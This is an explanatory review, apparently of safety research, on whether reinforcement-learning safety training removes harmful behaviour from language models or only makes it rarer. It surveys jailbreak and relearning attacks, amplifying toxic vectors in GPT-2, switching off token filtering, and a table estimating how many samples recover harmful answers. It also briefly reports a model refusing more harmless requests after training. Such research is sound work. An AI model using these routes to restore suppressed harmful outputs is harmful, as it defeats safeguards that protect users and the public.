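# Reinforcement learning as reweighting: does safety training remove harmful behaviour or only make it rarer?

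## The argument and the training methods it is about

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers turn such a program into a chat assistant through several rounds of training. Part of this work, usually called safety training, aims to stop the assistant from helping with fraud, weapons, malware and other harm. Assistants trained this way refuse most harmful requests when people put them plainly, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get the same model to give the harmful answer.

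One explanation for these failures is based on how reinforcement learning works. A model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. Some researchers hold that this adds little new to a language model and mostly shifts probability among answers it could already give. If safety training does the same, the model may still be able to give harmful answers, only less often, and someone might get them by asking enough times, wording the request cleverly or training the model a little further. This matters most for models whose weights (the numbers that define them) are free to download, since anyone can then try all three.

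### From raw text to an assistant

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to each token that could come first, then to each that could come second given the first, and so on. The probability of a whole response y is the product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Software usually draws a response at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. A model therefore has a distribution over answers to any request, and every kind of training changes that distribution. Suppose someone asks for an email that tricks people into giving away their bank passwords.

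In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released the data and the intermediate models from every stage, which makes the family unusually useful for questions like this one. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's (2025) textbook on these methods, gives the example of a large base model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Given the password request, a base model might write the email. It might also add three more requests, as if completing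 a list, or produce a forum reply scolding whoever asked. Refusals occur in ordinary text too, so the base model can already produce some.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses written by people or other models. For the password request, the example would be a polite refusal. Training raises the probability of that text, whether or not the model would ever have produced it without training.

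In Lambert's account, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes three steps. Developers start with a model that can follow instructions. They collect people's judgements about which responses are better and fit a second model, the reward model, to those judgements. Then the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards high-scoring responses. A KL penalty usually discourages the model's distribution from moving away from that of a reference model, commonly the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. If the human judges preferred refusals, a refusal scores higher than the fraudulent email and becomes more probable. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward-model-based reinforcement learning loop and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses instead.

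Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. There is no answer key for judging replies to the password request, so plain RLVR is of little use there. But according to *RLSR* (2025), RLHF and RLVR share one objective and differ only in where the reward comes from. That shared objective is the main reason to think a finding about mathematics training might carry over to safety.

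Many RLVR systems use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the model samples a group of responses with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, and each response receives an "advantage":

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose the model answers the password request eight times, refusing seven times (reward 1) and writing the email once (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so each refusal gets an advantage of about +0.38 and the email gets about −2.65, which sharply lowers the email's probability. If all eight responses are refusals, every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no training signal for this request, even if the ninth sample would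 have been the email.

In practice, every sampled response to a request can be unsafe, which leaves no safe one to reinforce. To produce some refusals, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) added a safety instruction to the prompt during training, then removed it for the test (*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*).

### The four premises

GRPO is an on-policy method, meaning that it trains a model on responses the model itself has just sampled. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) states that such a method can reinforce only behaviours that the model already generates.

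1. Reinforcement learning mainly reweights outputs that the base model already gives.
2. Safety training works in the same way.
3. Reweighting leaves harmful outputs some probability.
4. That remainder is enough to recover them, by repeated sampling, by prompts or by further training.

The conclusion is that safety training suppresses harmful behaviour, making it rare but easy to restore, and does not remove it. If training removed the behaviour, the model would be no easier to push into it than a comparable model that never had it.

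Premises 1 and 3 can hardly be false if read literally, because a language model gives nearly every string of tokens some probability, however tiny. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), whose *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* is the main source for premise 1, concede that even random tokens would produce a correct solution in an astronomical number of tries. They therefore look at what a model produces in a realistic number of tries, such as 128 or 1,024. The safety argument needs a similar limit, so the harmful answer should count as surviving only if the model still gives it in a realistic number of tries, or if a prompt or a little training can bring it back.

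Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) draw the inference explicitly in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*. They argue that safety training raises the probability of refusals the model could already produce, while the model keeps its ability from pretraining to write harmful content: "only its manifestation probability has been suppressed". They also infer that refusals are unlikely to carry over to attacks unlike those in the training data. This second claim does not follow from the four premises, since a shift in probability could in principle spread across many kinds of prompt or stay confined to a few.

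They rely on two papers for premise 1, but only one supports it. In that paper, Yue and colleagues conclude that the solutions an RLVR-trained model finds were already within its base model's reach. They also report that the trained models solve fewer problems than their base models when both get many tries. If safety training made a model lose harmful outputs in the same way, premise 3 would be in doubt.

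Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, disputing the hypothesis that RLVR "merely re-weights existing reasoning paths". They object that the usual measure gives credit for right answers reached through faulty reasoning. Their own proof, however, presents GRPO as making sound chains of reasoning more probable and unsound ones less so, which is a kind of reweighting. They reject the claim that RLVR does only this, and the argument about safety depends on that claim.

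Shida and colleagues also ran their own experiment, using 70 prompts on one open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A combination of known jailbreak techniques succeeded in five of seven categories of harm, while a single technique succeeded in one. This result fits the argument, but it fits other explanations equally well, including two from earlier work that the paper describes. One is that a model has learned to be both helpful and safe, and a prompt can bring those aims into conflict. The other is that a model's general abilities come from far more varied data than its safety training uses, so it can understand kinds of requests that it never learned to refuse. Neither explanation requires reinforcement learning, so a model that had learned to refuse purely by imitation could fail in the same way.

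Besides RLHF, OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b to rank instructions by their source and to reason about safety before answering, and the jailbreaks may have exploited a weakness in either. The experiment did not measure how probable the harmful answers were before safety training began, or include an otherwise identical model that had learned its refusals from the same material by imitation alone. Both would help show whether reweighting caused the failure.

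### How much of safety training is reinforcement learning

Premise 2 needs separate evidence, because developers also teach safety through SFT and preference optimisation. Olmo 3 shows how much these methods can matter. Latif and colleagues tested the model released at each training stage of the 7-billion-parameter Instruct version on two public collections of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. Another language model labelled each answer safe or unsafe. They also ran SORRY-Bench's own grader, which judges whether the answer fulfils the request.

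| Stage of Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Unsafe, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe, AILuminate | Fulfilled, SORRY-Bench's own grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| After SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| After DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |

The large drop comes with SFT, and reinforcement learning leaves the model no safer than SFT did on any of the three measures. The difference between 3.0% and 3.9% means little, since a second run of the same SFT model also gave 3.9%. The rise on AILuminate from 4.8% to 9.8% is too large to dismiss that way. The model gave one answer to each request, choosing the most probable token at every step, so the table does not show how much probability remained on harmful answers, which is what premise 3 concerns.

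The training data are consistent with this account. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists 49,373 examples from the safety dataset WildGuardMix and 10,957 from another, CoCoNot, in Olmo 3's SFT data. The preference data include a further 12,037 pairs from WildGuardMix and 2,203 from CoCoNot.

*DeepSeekMath* writes the update for every one of these methods in the same form, as a push on the log-probability of each token in a response, multiplied by a coefficient. Under SFT, the responses come from a fixed dataset and the coefficient is always 1. Under GRPO, the model generates the responses itself, and the coefficient depends on the reward and can be negative. SFT could also be called reweighting in the sense that it changes probabilities, but it can make a refusal likely that the base model would not have produced in any feasible number of tries. The reasoning behind premise 1, that a model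 can reinforce only what it samples, therefore does not apply to SFT. Similarly, Yue and colleagues find that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, can add reasoning patterns that RLVR does not.

This weakens premise 2 but gives little support to the idea that safety training removes anything. SFT on refusals lowers the total probability of other responses, because probabilities sum to one, but it never shows the model the harmful email as a response to avoid. It might leave the email just as recoverable as reinforcement learning would, or more so. The argument's conclusion could therefore be true even though the reasoning from premise 2 is faulty.

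Reinforcement learning plays a larger part in other pipelines. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI's method for its o1 and o3 models uses an SFT stage to instil the initial behaviour and then a reinforcement learning stage. A later version of the method changes mainly the second stage. The earlier version scored whether the model correctly refused, while the later one penalises unsafe answers according to their severity and rewards helpfulness in safe ones. In both versions, reinforcement learning starts from a model that SFT has already changed, so it reweights the SFT model's outputs and not the base model's, contrary to premise 1.

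Olmo 3 also includes models that skip SFT and train the base model directly with reinforcement learning, using rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or general tasks. None of these is a safety domain, yet the rate of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench fell from 39.0% to 10.3% with instruction-following rewards and rose to 55.7% with general-task rewards. This is roughly what one would expect if the base model could already produce both harmful and harmless answers and the reward changed how often it gave each. Latif and colleagues caution that the models differ in training data as well as in objective, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

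Reinforcement learning can also be the training stage that increases refusals most. Ettinger and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter Think version, which reasons at length before it answers, on harmful requests worded to get past safeguards. The model refused 17.6% of them after SFT, 17.5% after DPO and 25.6% after a first run of reinforcement learning. Olmo 3.1, the version with an extended run, refused 71.7%. It also answered fewer harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, 92.3% compared with 99.7% for the earlier version.

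## What it means for a behaviour to be suppressed, removed or latent

Olmo 3.1's 71.7% refusal rate measures its behaviour on one set of prompts. The argument about reinforcement learning concerns what such a model could still do, which is harder to measure and easy to describe imprecisely.

A model has a capability if it can produce certain content under some prompt or after a small change to its weights. It has a disposition if it tends to produce that content in given circumstances. An occurrence is a single instance of the model producing it. A model whose pretraining data included thousands of phishing emails can probably write one. If it does so whenever someone asks plainly, it also has a disposition to comply with plain requests. Safety training might remove the disposition but leave the capability. A model can also have the disposition without the capability, as when a weak model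 agrees to every request for malware but produces programs that do not run.

Safety scores often fail to distinguish refusal from inability. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the grader StrongREJECT, which gives a high score only to an answer that both complies and contains specific, relevant information. A low score can therefore mean that the model refused or that it did not know how to answer.

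### The packed glass

Philosophers have long argued about how what a thing does relates to what it is disposed to do. On the simplest account, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dispositions* (2006) describes a counterexample from Johnston and Bird. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material does not break when struck, yet it still seems to be fragile. In Johnston's term, the packing masks the disposition.

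Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, mentions that glass-blowers anneal a newly made joint to make it less fragile. Annealing changes the glass itself, whereas packing it does not. Lewis held that two things with the same intrinsic properties, under the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions. On this view, a packed glass is exactly as fragile as an unpacked one from the same production line.

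Some safeguards are plainly packing, such as a separate program that blocks harmful answers before they reach the user. The model's weights stay the same, so anyone who gets a copy of them has the unprotected model. Safety training changes the weights, so by Lewis's standard the trained model is no longer a duplicate of the base model and need not share its dispositions. But the change might only be packing inside the model, leaving intact whatever produced the harmful answers.

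Philosophers disagree about whether something inside an object can mask one of the object's own dispositions, meaning that it stops the disposition from showing without removing it. *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* (Kittle, 2015) discusses the case of aluminium, which has the kind of microstructure that disposes metals to rust but forms an oxide layer in moist air that stops the process. Choi finds it absurd to say that aluminium is disposed to rust and that its own oxide layer masks the disposition, while Clarke thinks that some masks are internal.

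Kittle resolves this by specifying the circumstances in which an object has a disposition and how reliably the object shows it. Suppose a factory worker wraps some breakable objects in foam, and a vandal tries to smash them without unwrapping them. The vases survive, but the badly wrapped objects break. The worker is right that every object would break if struck unwrapped, and the vandal is right that the vases do not break when struck through foam. Their claims are compatible because they describe different dispositions.

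Similarly, "disposed to write phishing emails" means little until someone specifies whether the circumstance is a plain request, a jailbreak, or a little more training. A model may lose the first of these dispositions and keep the others. The question of packing or annealing therefore has two parts: how wide a range of circumstances the training covers, and whether the disposition's causal basis survives. Lewis uses "causal basis" to mean the property of the glass that, together with the blow, causes it to break.

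### Four tests

Researchers can check for a harmful behaviour in four ways, listed here from the weakest evidence of removal to the strongest.

| Test | What a model must show to pass | What may survive a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | The behaviour is rare on the prompts that ordinary users send | Harmful answers to unusual prompts |
| All prompts | The behaviour is rare on every prompt, including prompts designed to bring it out | Knowledge or skill that a little training restores |
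| Retraining | Teaching the behaviour costs at least as much as in a comparable model that never had it | Machinery that something stops retraining from reaching |
| Internal machinery | The parts of the model that produced the behaviour are gone | Parts that the search missed |

A behaviour is suppressed if the model does not show it on ordinary prompts but retraining easily brings it back. It is removed only if retraining the model to show it takes as much effort as teaching it from scratch. A behaviour is latent if it does not appear in ordinary use but someone can recover it, by prompting or by training, with less effort than teaching it from scratch.

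The two prompt tests differ in more than the number of prompts. If H is the set of harmful responses and p(H | x) is the chance that the model gives one of them to prompt x, then the tests measure:

ordinary prompts: the average of p(H | x) over the prompts that users send

all prompts: the largest p(H | x) over any prompt x

Averaging a model's behaviour over prompts would hide a jailbreak that works every time but that hardly anyone knows. The average is also hard to define. Manley and Wasserman propose that a glass is fragile if it would break in a suitable proportion of the cases where something strikes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there are infinitely many such cases and no obvious way to compare the sizes of infinite sets. The same objection applies to a proportion of all possible prompts, so the worst case is a better measure.

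Nobody can try every prompt, however. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the example of RMU, a technique meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. It held up well against many automated attacks, but hand-written ones later succeeded. The test should also count only prompts that do not supply the harmful content, because any model that can copy text would produce a phishing email if the prompt contained one and told the model to copy it.

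### Why a probability above zero proves nothing

It is tempting to skip all this and say that a behaviour survives as long as its probability is above zero. The way a language model computes probabilities rules that out. At each step the model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and compares h with a similar list e for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of token w is:

p(w | text so far) = exp(e_w · h) / Σ_v exp(e_v · h)

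The softmax function gives every token, and therefore every string of tokens, a positive probability, because the exponential of any finite number is positive.

A model that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives any particular 100-token phishing email a probability of (1/50,000)¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. That is above zero, but it would be silly to call the email latent in an untrained model. Many different emails would count as phishing, but even their combined probability is far too small for anyone to sample one by chance.

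Even a probability of exactly zero would not prove that a behaviour has been removed. Software that runs a language model often discards improbable tokens or always picks the most probable one. Either setting can make a harmful answer impossible without changing the model's weights, and a user with a copy of the model can switch it off. Orgad and colleagues list changing the token-selection method as one of the known ways around safety training.

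A test needs both a realistic limit on the number of samples and a comparison with a model that never learned the behaviour. The comparison matters even more when the evidence comes from retraining.

### The comparison that retraining needs

If a safety-trained model begins to write phishing emails on request after training on 100 examples, it may have retained the behaviour all along, or it may have learned it from those examples. A capable language model picks up almost any kind of text quickly, so 100 examples might have been enough even for a model that had never been trained on a phishing email. Deeb and Roger identify this lack of "a reliable baseline for comparison" as the main problem with measuring how fast a model relearns.

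To test whether a behaviour such as writing phishing emails is latent, researchers need to compare the safety-trained model with a second model, as similar as possible, that never had the behaviour. They would train both on the same examples and count how many each needs to reach the same rate of harmful answers. If the safety-trained model needs 100 and the other needs 5,000, the behaviour was latent. If both need 100, the result shows only that writing phishing emails is easy to learn. A natural choice for the second model is one whose developers filtered the relevant text out of its pretraining data.

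*UNO* (2025) applied this control to image generators. The comparison model, a "retraining oracle", had never been trained on the images that the other models were supposed to forget. All the models then received 20 examples of the forgotten class and 50 training updates. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, every model that had supposedly forgotten an attribute recovered it more readily than the oracle learned it, so the attribute had stayed latent. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, every such model produced less of the forgotten class than the oracle did. Each figure comes from a single run and 128 generated images, so the difference between the two datasets may not be reliable.

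The MNIST models were harder to teach than one that had never seen the digit. They meet the definition of removal, but the forgetting procedure may have made learning harder without erasing the old knowledge. Deeb and Roger point out that some methods deliberately slow later training. If a model relearns faster than its control, that is good evidence of latency, but slow relearning is weaker evidence that nothing is left.

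The two models should also start from about the same rate of harmful answers, because the size of a rebound is hard to interpret when they begin at different levels. For this reason, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares versions whose accuracy on the forgotten material was nearly identical before any retraining.

For facts, the second model is unnecessary. Deeb and Roger applied unlearning methods to sets of unrelated facts, such as the years of various 20th-century events. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Nobody can work out the year of one event from the years of the others, so any test answers the model recovered must already have been in its weights. For facts learned in pretraining, the models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining.

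Their standard for removal is correspondingly strict, requiring zero mutual information between the weights and the answer. For example, a model has truly lost the date of the World Health Organization's founding only if its weights would not have been predictably different had the organization been founded in 1949 instead of 1948.

This design is hard to apply to harmful behaviours because, unlike dates, they are not independent of each other. A model that learns to write ten kinds of scam also learns something about writing an eleventh. If it then writes the eleventh, it may already have had the skill or may have learned it from the other ten, and only a comparison model can help tell which.

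### Seven vectors in GPT-2

Researchers can examine a model's internals directly instead of inferring them from its behaviour. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) did so in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, using GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters. The model was very small by 2024 standards, but the experiment remains a clear example of training that leaves the mechanism behind a behaviour in place.

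GPT-2 medium has 24 layers. Part of each layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), adds 4,096 fixed vectors to the model's running representation of the text, x, in varying amounts:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ mᵢ vᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ)

Each vᵢ makes some words more likely and others less. Its partner kᵢ, the key vector, determines how much vᵢ contributes for a given text, and σ is a fixed function that keeps mᵢ close to zero unless x and kᵢ match. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on about 560,000 comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, then selected the 128 vectors vᵢ closest to the toxic direction. The top-ranked vectors made swear words and insults more likely. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model's average toxicity score was 0.453. Subtracting just one of these vectors in the last layer lowered it to 0.305.

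Lee and colleagues then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, which lowered the score to 0.208. The weights, including the toxic vectors, barely changed. But many tiny shifts in earlier layers added up to an offset in x, so x no longer matched the toxic key vectors and the toxic vectors stayed mostly inactive. To confirm this, they made the key vectors of the seven most toxic vectors ten times larger. The score rose to 0.458, about the same as before DPO, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

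GPT-2 medium clearly fails the machinery test for toxic language, because the causal basis survived and training kept it from being triggered. It would be rash to conclude much more, since the model only continues text and had never learned to refuse anything. Swearing takes no skill, so its return is weak evidence about a model's ability to write working malware. The training method was also DPO, not on-policy reinforcement learning. Turning up seven vectors restored toxicity, which shows that those vectors are enough to produce it, but not that DPO reduced it by turning them down.

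In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Lee, repeated the DPO training on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. In each model before DPO, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to the activity they had after DPO. This reproduced 24% of the drop in toxicity in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. The rest came from small shifts spread over all the MLP neurons, nearly half of which pushed towards toxicity. The original explanation was therefore incomplete, especially for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The broader picture held up, since the vectors vᵢ again barely changed, and Yang and colleagues conclude that harmful capabilities from pretraining are "merely thinly masked".

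In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) trained a small add-on that could only strengthen or weaken a model's existing internal features. They argued mathematically that this is enough to approximate the behavioural changes that post-training produces. This makes it plausible that safety training works without creating or removing any features, though it does not show that ordinary safety training works this way.

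### Changes inside larger models

Work on modern assistants suggests that safety training changes models more deeply than the GPT-2 experiment implies. Orgad and colleagues looked for individual weights that help a model write harmful answers but matter little for harmless tasks, and set them to zero. In models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, removing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights (roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in the smallest model) sharply reduced harmful answers, even under strong jailbreaks. The models kept most of their general ability, with the largest loss in following instructions. Weights found using malware requests also mattered for hate speech and other unrelated harms.

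Orgad and colleagues could damage harmful abilities without damaging harmless ones much more cleanly in safety-trained models than in their base models. In a base model, the two seem to share more of the same weights, so damaging one damages the other. In Olmo 3, the separation grew gradually during training. After SFT, it depended largely on the model's tendency to refuse and collapsed once the researchers disabled refusal. From the DPO stage on, they could impair the model's underlying ability to write harmful answers.

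This fits neither packing nor annealing very well. Training had reorganised the machinery, which packing would not do, but the machinery still worked under a jailbreak. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully distinguish the effect of safety training from that of additional training in general. They did find some evidence that safety training is the cause. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, showed no such separation once they disabled refusal.

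Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a separate safety mechanism in five Llama and Qwen models, in the form of directions in the weights that affect only safety, and did not find one. The directions in which safety training had moved the weights most strongly affected other abilities too. Changes along them strengthened harmful behaviour after harmful training and mathematical skill after mathematical training. When the researchers filtered those directions out of a later round of training that mixed good and bad examples, harmfulness and usefulness both fell.

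The two results are compatible, because one concerns a handful of individual weights and the other a direction that runs through all of them, and the parts of a model that write harmful answers may differ from the parts that make it safe. But they show a weakness in the machinery test. Whether researchers find separate machinery depends on what form they expect it to take, so failing to find it is poor evidence that it is gone.

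The DPO findings may also not apply to reinforcement learning. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with six methods on the same source of general preference data. They then measured how easily a simple classifier could tell preferred from rejected answers using the models' internal activity. GRPO made the answers easier to separate, DPO made them harder to separate in two of the three models, and PPO, the classic algorithm for RLHF, had little effect. The study shows that two methods can push a model towards similar preferences while changing its internal activity differently. Its data covered general helpfulness more than safety, so it does not show what GRPO does to harmful behaviour.

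### Where the tests disagree

A model might learn in pretraining which household chemicals give off a poisonous gas when mixed. If it never brings this up, refuses to explain how to make the gas, and warns a user who is about to mix the chemicals by accident, the harmful behaviour is absent on ordinary prompts. But a test for the fact itself, like Deeb and Roger's, would find it at once, and the model needs that fact to give the warning. Whether the model fails depends on whether the developer wanted to remove only the instructions for making the gas or also the knowledge that the chemicals produce it. Orgad and colleagues found that the ability to write harmful answers can be separated to some extent from knowledge about harm. Models that could no longer write harmful answers could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger, though they sometimes refused to until the researchers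 started the answer for them.

Prompting and retraining can also give opposite results. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes a version of the model Yi-6B that had unlearned a set of material. Jailbreaks, other prompt attacks, examples placed in the prompt and reducing the numerical precision of the weights all failed to bring the material back, but further training succeeded. The material was lost for practical purposes to anyone who can only send prompts to a company's server, but it may only have been hidden from someone who can download the weights. Comparing the model with one that had never seen the material would help to settle whether it was hidden or lost.

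The models with deleted weights are harder to classify. They stopped giving usable harmful answers under jailbreaks, and they often produced incoherent text when Orgad and colleagues prevented them from refusing. Training on harmful examples then largely, but not fully, restored the ability, which the researchers take as a sign that much of the underlying knowledge had survived. However, some of the retrained models imitated the form of a harmful answer without its usable content. A model that had never been able to write such answers might learn their form from the same examples, so some of the apparent recovery could be the models learning something new.

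## How reweighting changes the probability of a harmful output

A model may keep all the mechanisms it needs to write a phishing email and still almost never write one. Premise 3 holds that reweighting leaves harmful outputs some probability. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a short formula gives the probability that would remain if training reached its best possible result on a single prompt. This probability is never zero, but depending on one setting, the model might write the email in one answer out of six, or write it so rarely that nobody would ever see it.

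### Deriving the formula

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start from the quantity that this kind of training tries to maximise. For one prompt, let p₀(y) be the probability that the reference model gives response y, p(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. The objective is:

J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log( p(y) / p₀(y) )

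The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero when p and p₀ are identical and grows as they become more different. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, works through the maximisation line by line. Probabilities must sum to one, so any increase for one response has to come from others. At the best possible p, moving a sliver of probability from one response to another cannot raise J, which means that an extra sliver must be worth the same wherever it goes. Differentiating J with respect to p(y) gives that worth, and it must equal some constant c for every response:

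r(y) − β log( p(y) / p₀(y) ) − β = c

Rearranging gives:

log( p(y) / p₀(y) ) = r(y)/β − (c + β)/β

The last term is the same for every response, so after exponentiating it becomes a constant factor, 1/Z:

p(y) = p₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(y) exp( r(y)/β )

The new probability of a response is its old probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Fan notes that the objective J is strictly concave, which means it has a single peak, so no other distribution achieves as high a value.

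Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring response, regardless of the reference model.

### Safety training as a Bayesian update

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior belief by the strength of new evidence and rescales the result. The reference model, usually the SFT model, acts as the prior, and exp(r/β) as the strength of the evidence.

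In an example from Korbak and colleagues, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. Suppose a grader gives a phishing email a 1% chance of being acceptable and a refusal a 99% chance, and the reference model writes the email 60% of the time and refuses otherwise. With β = 1, Bayes' rule lowers the email's probability from 60% to (0.6 × 0.01) / (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.99), or about 1.5%. A smaller β gives the grader's verdict more weight, so setting β to 0.1 has the same effect as getting that verdict from ten independent graders.

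This is why the email remains possible. A Bayesian who gives a hypothesis some initial credence will never reach zero unless the evidence rules it out completely. For a chatbot that must never swear, Korbak and colleagues describe a target distribution that deletes every text containing a curse from the original distribution and scales up the rest in proportion. Deleting a text corresponds to giving it a reward of minus infinity in the formula, but developers use finite rewards.

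Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian analogy is incomplete. It does not explain why the average reward in earlier RLHF experiments rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout training.

### The harmful answers keep their proportions

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another cancels Z:

p(y₁) / p(y₂) = [ p₀(y₁) / p₀(y₂) ] · exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β )

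If two responses earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) stress in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this is true for any β. They are concerned with good answers, since training will not make a rare correct solution more common relative to an equally rewarded familiar one. Applied to harmful answers, the same result gives the most exact sense in which reweighting leaves a behaviour intact.

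Suppose that 70% of the reference model's phishing emails impersonate a bank and 30% a delivery company, and that the reward is 0 for any phishing email and 1 for any refusal. After training, phishing emails are much rarer, but those that remain are just as well written, and 70% of them still impersonate a bank. Someone who kept sampling and threw away every refusal would get the same mix of emails as from the reference model, but would need more samples. Once a response has begun in a way that only phishing emails do, the formula gives its next words the same probabilities as before training.

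Reweighting preserves the relative probabilities of harmful answers only if they receive equal rewards. OpenAI's later safety training deliberately breaks this condition by penalising unsafe answers according to their severity. With β = 0.1, a reward difference of 0.2 changes the ratio between the probabilities of two harmful answers by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Milder answers would therefore make up a larger share of the remaining harmful answers, so training would change the kind of harmful behaviour as well as its frequency.

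### One request at five settings of β

With only two levels of reward, the formula reduces to a rule about odds. If Δ is the reward gap between safe and harmful answers, then:

new odds of a harmful answer = old odds × exp( −Δ/β )

Take a request that gets a harmful answer with probability 0.6, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and a reward gap of 1.

| β | Odds fall by a factor of | Probability of a harmful answer | Samples needed for an even chance of seeing one |
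|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 17% | 4 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 1% | 69 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 7 in 100,000 | about 10,000 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 3 in a billion | about 220 million |
| 0.01 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 6 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | about 10⁴³ |

At β = 0.1, someone who asks 10,000 times has about a 49% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Generating that many answers with a downloaded model is tedious but takes little compute. Halving β reduces the chance over the same 10,000 samples to about 3 in 100,000. Harmful outputs keep some probability in every row, but someone could plausibly recover them by asking again only in the first three.

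No particular value of β marks the boundary, because β affects the result only through the ratio Δ/β. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β. The β needed also depends on how often the reference model already produces acceptable outputs. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) inverts the rule to find the β that achieves a chosen success rate. To make 90% of outputs acceptable, β must be about 0.23 if the reference model succeeds 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. To reduce harmful answers to one in a million, β must be about 0.07 for the request in the table, but 0.14 is enough for a request that starts at one harmful answer in a thousand.

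The effect also compounds over several rounds of training. If developers train at β = 0.1, adopt the result as the new reference model and train again at the same setting, the odds of a harmful output fall by a factor of e²⁰ in total, the same as after one round at β = 0.05. The final model can therefore be very far from the original even if every round uses a fairly strong penalty.

The KL penalty only weakly protects the old behaviour. Dymetman shows that deleting every unacceptable response, and keeping the rest in proportion, gives a finite divergence of −log A, where A is the reference model's rate of acceptable answers. For the request in the table, this is −log 0.4, or about 0.92. At β = 0.1, a model that never gives a harmful answer scores only 0.000007 lower on the objective than the optimal model, which gives one 7 times in 100,000. The objective does favour keeping some harmful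 answers, but by a margin too small to detect in any real training run.

For the same reason, a small divergence from the reference model is poor evidence that harmful behaviour has survived. Deleting a behaviour that appeared in 1% of answers increases the divergence by only 0.01. This is because, as *ARMOR* (2026) describes, this form of KL penalises a model for producing text to which the reference model assigns low probability, but not for losing kinds of text that the reference model produces.

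### When the reward is wrong

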